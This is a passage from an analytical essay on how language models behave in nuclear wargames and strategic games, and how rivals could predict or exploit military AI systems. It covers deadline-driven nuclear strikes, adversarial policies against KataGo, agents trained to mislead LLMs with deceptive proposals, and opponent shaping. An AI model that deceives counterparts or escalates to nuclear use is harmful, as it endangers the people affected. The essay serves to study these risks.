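GPT-5.2's change under a deadline is probably not just luck. If its six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, all six would have landed in the deadline games only about 3% of the time.

The claim that restraint caused GPT-5.2's defeats is weaker. It lost four games without a deadline, three to Claude and one to Gemini. Claude won every game it played against another model in those conditions, including all three against Gemini, which played aggressively. GPT-5.2 therefore did no worse against Claude than an aggressive player did. The models' written reasoning is better evidence that rivals took advantage of GPT-5.2's caution, because they wrote that they were doing so before they moved, but we can't be sure that a model's written reasoning determines its choice.

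It is also hard to say what changed GPT-5.2's behaviour, because the scenarios with deadlines differed from the others in more than the deadline. Those without one were about allies watching for weakness, or a rising power challenging a declining one. In one scenario with a deadline, the players were told that a nuclear attack was imminent and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that defeat would mean the end of the government and that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. The contest for minerals best separates the two, because it had a deadline but no threat to the nation's existence, and GPT-5.2 won both of its games there with nuclear strikes.

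Running out of time wasn't enough by itself to make GPT-5.2 strike. The models knew that every game would stop after 40 turns, and two of GPT-5.2's games without a deadline went that far. In one, Claude escalated suddenly on turn 40, signalling 175 but choosing 850. In the other, GPT-5.2 played against itself, and the losing copy let the game end without striking. GPT-5.2 may have needed to be told that defeat at the deadline would be final.

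Other research shows that such wording can matter. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a state should do in 76 nuclear crises. Three of the eight chose nuclear options more often when added sentences said the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Overall, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. In Payne's tournament, at least 41% of moves were at the nuclear end of the ladder. The two studies define their options differently, but the gap suggests that a long contest for territory leads to more aggression than a single question.

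Panda and Reddie make the more basic criticism that wargames are a way to study human judgment under pressure, which a game without people can't do. Such a game provides data about language models but little evidence of how a crisis between human leaders would unfold. Payne largely agrees, though he hopes that models could stand in for people once researchers know where the models' reasoning differs from ours.

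This criticism weakens the headlines more than it weakens the evidence here, because we need data about machines to judge whether they are easy to coerce. It still matters for whether a human adversary could do the coercing. Claude learned to exploit GPT-5.2, but a human rival might have been too frightened of nuclear war to push as far as Claude did, or might have noticed sooner that a deadline was making GPT-5.2 more likely to take extreme risks.

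Newer versions have since replaced all three models, and Payne said in February that some follow-up work was already under way. Other researchers have built their own games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes one for nine models in which only one side has nuclear weapons and wins by launching them. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, whose full title includes the answer "We Don't Know", League and Dawson (2026) had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. Because these games differ from Payne's, they don't show whether newer models would play his game the same way.

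### Cooperative models among hostile ones

Like GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model did badly because it was too trusting. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered earlier models in tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperated got 3 points each, and two who cheated got 1 each. If only one cheated, the cheater got 5 and the other player got nothing. After each round, there was a fixed chance, disclosed to the players, that the match would end.

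The chance that each round is the last determines whether cheating scores more points than cooperating. Suppose your partner cooperates until you cheat once, then cheats for the rest of the match. If the chance is 10%, always cooperating earns you 30 points on average and always cheating earns 14. If it is 75%, cooperating earns 4 and cheating earns 5.3, because the match will probably end before your partner can punish you. Both strategies earn the same at 50%.

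The main tournaments began with two copies each of ten standard computer strategies and two language models, for a total of 24 players. After each phase, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. When the chance of a match ending was 10%, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88% of its moves and grew from two copies to three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated almost as often and stayed at two.

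With the chance at 75%, Gemini cooperated in only 2% of its moves. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96%, more than before, and had disappeared by the third phase. Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places, and the rest went to a strategy that always opens by cheating.

GPT-4o mini was easy to exploit because it didn't calculate. It had information about how short the matches would be but cooperated anyway, while Gemini, which adjusted to the odds, did very well. This supports the view that a soft goal or a fixed habit makes a machine vulnerable, and that better calculation might protect it. But the tournament ran only once under these conditions, and its rules magnified small differences. Gemini averaged 2.21 points per move and GPT-4o mini 2.17. Outside the tournament, a gap of less than 2% would rarely decide which side dominates and which is eliminated.

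The players in these matches also could not threaten each other in words, so a cooperative model could be cheated but could not give in to a demand. A company's models change in behavior from one generation to the next. The Claude model in a later round of the 2025 tournaments was the most forgiving of the three language models, while its successor in the nuclear crises was the most effective hawk.

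### A calculating machine that did the pushing

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an Arctic wargame in which ChatGPT 4.0 played the attacking side, Russia, against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. George Mason University's National Security Institute, which also organised the Taiwan wargame, ran it in November 2025. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Each turn, the AI had to weigh Russia's priorities and the interests of its institutions against a penalty for risking escalation.

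The AI used something very like salami tactics. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, stopped exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. It also used underwater drones to map weak points in undersea cables, in a way that Russia could deny. It justified a closed zone around the platform as a scientific safety measure, citing a treaty that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, allows no such zones. But other moves divided the allies between those who wanted to stay firm and those who feared losing public support.

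Experts on Russia who reviewed the game found the AI logical and measured, perhaps excessively so. It made no nuclear threats, and one expert noticed that it rarely played chicken, which he thought the Kremlin often does. Wolfe attributes this caution partly to the game's penalty for escalation and partly to the text that such models learn from. The game therefore shows that a model can carry out cautious coercion when its instructions favour it, but does not show that calculating machines prefer it.

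Participants also found that the AI sometimes kept up the pressure whatever NATO did. Wolfe recommends that future versions pull back sharply when NATO makes a credible and decisive commitment of force, which suggests that this one didn't. Such an AI would be hard to deter, although its opponents could predict that it would take another small step. A similar OpenAI model had been far more cautious in the Taiwan wargame, but it was advising an American president, while this one had orders to pursue Russian interests.

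## Can an adversary foresee what today's AI systems will do?

The officers who faced ChatGPT in the Arctic wargame could guess that it would take another small step. Claude and Gemini made similar guesses about GPT-5.2 and lost when it changed its behaviour before a deadline. By contrast, the attacker in the worked examples who took six slices of territory knew exactly when the machine would start to fight, and the driver who threw out his steering wheel knew that the machine would swerve. Much of the case that a calculating machine is easy to bully depends on real adversaries having that kind of knowledge, as does the hope that a machine could deter attacks by showing everyone how it will respond.

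### Reading, copying and watching

An adversary might predict what a machine will do by reading the rule it follows, rehearsing against a copy of the machine, or inferring its habits from its past actions.

An adversary can predict a machine's decisions by reading its code if the code contains the rule it decides by. The machine that guarded 20 slices compared two numbers, and anyone with its code could make the same comparison. A large language model has no line of code that decides when to fight. Its answers come from billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusted during training. Nobody yet knows how to find the point at which the model would give up an island by examining its weights.

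A rival who obtained a model's written reasoning could still mispredict its actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, played repeated games with random payoffs and stated what it expected its opponent to do. The model would have earned more by playing the best response to that expectation in 8.5% of trials when it had two options, and in 28.1% when it had three. A rival who assumed that the model would act on its stated beliefs would have mispredicted it in those trials, and a military crisis offers far more than three options.

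An adversary can test a copy of an AI system without understanding how it works. He sets up the crisis on his own computer, tries a move and sees how the copy responds, much as players in the game theory described earlier could simulate each other. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The company behind a commercial model keeps the weights private, but paying customers can query the model, and they might include a foreign intelligence service using a false name. In both cases, the adversary is testing a model closely related to the military system. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the base model they tested.

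An attacker can learn to predict any machine by watching it, but this takes a long time. The attacker in the earlier example should take a slice only if the chance of a fight is below about 14%. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, he would need to see the machine concede 21 times in a row, and it has only 20 slices. With a copy of the machine, he could run those 21 trials in an afternoon before taking anything.

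Machines can also do this kind of watching. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that starts from a baseline strategy and departs from it as it forms a view of its opponent's habits. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, it improved on the payoffs of other language-model agents by up to 127.6%. But its opponents played the same game repeatedly, whereas a country may face the same rival in a serious crisis only once in a decade.

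| | Secret system trained from scratch | System built on a commercial model | System built on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading its rule | Requires theft, and the weights would explain little | Requires theft, and the weights would explain little | Anyone can get the weights, but they explain little |
| Rehearsing against a copy | Requires theft | Possible with the public version, without the military instructions | Possible without limit, but also without the military instructions |
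| Inferring its habits | Possible but slow | Possible, with the public version as a guide | Possible, with the public version as a guide |

An armed force that adapts a public model saves years of work, but its rivals can practise on the same public model. If the force also retrains the model on secret data, that practice is less useful, though outsiders cannot tell how much less.

### One question, several answers

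Even a perfect copy of a model may not give the same answer twice. A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, then drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a model will write either "concede" or "fight", with probabilities of 86% and 14% at a temperature of 1. The chance of "fight" falls to 2.6% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 29% at 2. The owner could therefore move that chance well above or below the attacker's threshold by changing one setting that the attacker can't see. Most current models also write out some reasoning before they answer, so a chance difference in an early sentence can lead to a different conclusion.

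Lowering the temperature almost to zero makes a model give the same answer each time it gets exactly the same question, but the answer can still change if the wording changes slightly. The reports a model receives will differ from one crisis to the next.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) measured how much models' advice varies when they write it freely instead of choosing from a list. It tested five models, all since replaced, at a temperature of 1. Each model's answers to the same crisis differed far more than rewordings of the same advice would. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent.

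The models varied less when responding to a particular incident than when advising on the crisis as a whole. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that an incident leaves fewer reasonable responses. That would help an attacker, who usually chooses the incident.

### How stable are nuclear recommendations?

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, which Jensen and colleagues released in August 2026, tested eight models. They asked each model every question five times, at a temperature of 1, and shuffled the options each time. In the benchmark's 76 nuclear crises, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

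When a model answered each crisis question five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions. On 24%, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all.

Some models were much easier to predict than others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the same answer all five times on 72% of the crisis questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, did so on 25%. Most of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came from questions on which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so a rival who asked once and got a nuclear threat would have learned little about how it would answer again. Predictable models were not always more peaceful, since Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, though in under 2% of its answers.

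Agreement also varied by subject. When the question was whether a state should try to acquire nuclear weapons, all five answers agreed 99% of the time, and nearly all the answers opposed it. On arms control questions, all five agreed 65% of the time.

Changing the country that a model was advising could also change its advice. When Jensen and colleagues changed only the country in a scenario, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time on average for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in policy, since Pakistan does threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Adding the sentences about national survival described in the last section had a smaller effect, of at most 8 percentage points. A rival rehearsing against a copy of the model would therefore need to guess which country the real model was advising, which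 is easy, and how its instructions described the danger, which is harder.

These figures probably exaggerate how much trouble a patient rival would have. He only needs to find one kind of incident after which the model reliably backs down, and he could start with the 43% of questions that got five matching answers. Five answers are too few to be sure, because a model with a 14% chance of fighting would still concede five times in a row 47% of the time, but anyone with access to the model can check by asking the same question 500 times.

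Nobody asked experts the same questions five times, so there is no human baseline either. A president's answer might also depend on the wording of the question or the time of day.

### Beating a champion by playing badly

A rival may not need to predict a machine's behavior in general if he can find a situation it handles badly. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

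KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. The researchers could show this copy any position and see which moves it favoured, but they didn't have access to its weights. An early version of the attacker tricked KataGo into ending games while behind on points. The researchers added a rule that stopped this and trained the attacker again.

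The new attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary that beat the Go AI KataGo was a terrible Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes how Tony Wang, a member of the research team and a Go novice, beat the adversary convincingly. The adversary won against KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that human players easily see. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the stones.

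The attack on KataGo resembles a fait accompli more than a threat, since KataGo did not give way in response to a threat. In a military version, an adversary might make a series of ship movements that a machine rated as harmless until an island was surrounded. Like salami tactics, this would work because the machine misjudged where the small steps were heading, but here the cause would be a fault in its perception, which even a machine with excellent goals and unlimited patience could have.

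Researchers could not have found the weakness by reading KataGo's code. Once they knew what to look for, they examined the inside of the network and found a few components in one layer that responded differently when a ring of stones was on the board.

An attack on one program can work on another. Against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the attacker won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games without any practice, where an amateur would expect to win none. People adapted the attack better. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time, with no help from a computer. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could learn an attack on a public system and use it on a private one. A secret military machine might be vulnerable because its makers used the same training methods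 as everyone else.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with the dangerous ring. This soon made KataGo almost immune to the original attacker, but not to a retrained one. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker to find new ways to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist them. The third replaced KataGo's usual neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defence.

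| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on dangerous positions | 512 | 91% |
| The same program, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
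| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that won 91% of its games used a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones pointlessly. Most of the other attackers used variations on the ring. These variations look much alike to a human player, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against another.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games won only 4% when its opponent examined eight times as many positions. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker with a 65% win rate won only 27% of its games when KataGo searched 16 times as much. Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping any particular attack took little computing power. But so did creating new ones, and some took less than a tenth of the computing power that had gone into the program they beat.

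These appear to be the newest published tests in Go. Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an agent that trained against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in a game where players make proposals to each other. The agent did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the model with misleading proposals. A second agent trained against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, and exploited it in much the same way. Both models were using little reasoning and might have been harder to fool if they had used more.

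Another new agent was trained against an opponent that played something like tit for tat, cooperating with those who cooperated and punishing those who didn't. The agent found no way to exploit this opponent and learned to cooperate, because no other strategy did better. Anyone could learn the opponent's rule by playing against it, but knowing the rule didn't help them exploit it. This supports the earlier finding that GPT-5.2's predictable punishment encouraged people to cooperate.

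Better training may also make an AI system harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Solly learned by a method that aims for a strategy no opponent can exploit, which is one of the approaches Tseng and colleagues suggest for Go. Its developers trained attackers against frozen versions of it. The attackers gained about 1 unit per round against an early version, but only about 0.25 against versions with more training. The attackers still made gains, and stronger ones might make more.

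Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting a program keep learning while it is under attack, so that a frozen copy of it would go out of date. But the opponent could then influence what the program learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one language-model agent learned to steer what another learned over repeated games. A rival could, for example, behave well for years so that a military AI system learns to treat the rival's exercises near an island as harmless.

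### Does opacity weaken deterrence?

Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that opaque machine reasoning makes deterrence less reliable. Deterrence needs each side to signal clearly and understand what the other wants and fears. If a machine interprets the signals or recommends the reply, neither side may know why it reached its conclusion, and its speed leaves them less time to find out. Her main concern is inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately without realising that the other will see the act as a step towards war. This may happen even when the machines are working as their makers intended.

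Governments also mean different things by deterrence. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and covers active measures in advance as well as threats to retaliate. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy stresses keeping the adversary unsure of the scale, time and place of any retaliation. An AI system trained on Western ideas of deterrence might mistake a Russian move meant to restrain NATO for the start of an attack.

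Zatsepina considers the opposite view, that AI could reduce misunderstandings by analysing an adversary's behaviour faster and more accurately. She replies that this would require transparent algorithms, common procedures and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals rarely have. Her article is conceptual. She does not claim to know how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces, and she does not measure how often machines misread signals.

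The Go results complicate her argument. KataGo was as opaque to its attackers as to its builders, but the attackers could practise against it, so opacity did not affect both sides equally. Zatsepina describes a Russian military idea called reflexive control, which means shaping what an opponent perceives so that his own way of deciding leads him to do what you want. Doing this to a human leader takes deep knowledge of how he thinks, but an adversary might be able to do it to a machine with a copy of the system and enough computing power.

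### Frightening a rival without deterring him

A rival who can't tell what an opaque machine will do may be as wary of it as of a madman. But the earlier arithmetic suggests that such fear would often fail to protect the machine's owner.

Suppose the machine is erratic, and as likely to attack a neighbour who takes nothing as one who takes a slice. With the payoffs used earlier, the neighbour does better by taking the slice unless the machine is certain to attack. At a 50% chance of attack, for example, he loses 13.5 on average if he takes it and 16 if he doesn't. He has good reason to fear the machine, but that gives him no reason to leave the slice alone, and he may even decide to destroy the machine first.

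Erratic behaviour deters only if it is more likely after a theft than before one. In this example, the chance of a fight has to rise from 50% to at least 57% when he takes the slice. The variation that Jensen and colleagues measured across repeated runs would not deter him, because the scenario was the same each time. A real machine might still make more mistakes in a crisis, because on a quiet day nobody asks it whether to strike. That would give its owner some accidental protection, though the owner could not say how much.

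A leader who pretends to be mad can choose which issue to seem mad about, and can usually stop once he has what he wants. The owner of an erratic machine can't control when it acts erratically or when it stops. His opponent can't make himself safe by complying, because he doesn't know what sets the machine off, and he has little reason to trust the owner's promises if the owner doesn't know either. The machine described earlier, which rolled dice under a published rule, avoids this problem.

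Noise does much less harm to a machine with a firm policy. If the machine is meant to fight every theft and leave everyone else alone, but errs 10% of the time in each case, taking a slice still leaves the attacker far worse off on average than staying away. The main danger is then that the machine will fight neighbours who have taken nothing.

### What the owner doesn't know

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to study Go, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they did. Until they disclosed the attack, they could predict how KataGo would lose and its developer could not. An owner has to worry about every line of play, because an attacker needs to find only one that works. A military owner might also be reassured by the machine's confidence, which in KataGo's case was highest when it was playing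 into the attack.

The advantage is not permanent, because an attack may fail against the next version. The Go attacker that beat KataGo's latest network did poorly against a much earlier one, and attackers trained on that earlier network did poorly against later ones. The owner of a military AI system could therefore replace its model often and without notice, or keep several and choose between them at random. A rival with its own AI systems can also choose which model to use. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) reports that models' strategic abilities vary from one game to another, and that a player who learns which model to use can exploit this.

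Frequent changes of model would also make the machine harder for peaceful neighbours to understand. A government that had spent years learning the old machine's red lines would have to start again, and might cross a new one by accident. If the owner publishes the red lines and keeps them the same in every new model, neighbours know what to avoid, and only how the model will fight stays secret. But the owner then has to be sure that each new model will keep to those lines, and five matching answers from a test would not be enough.
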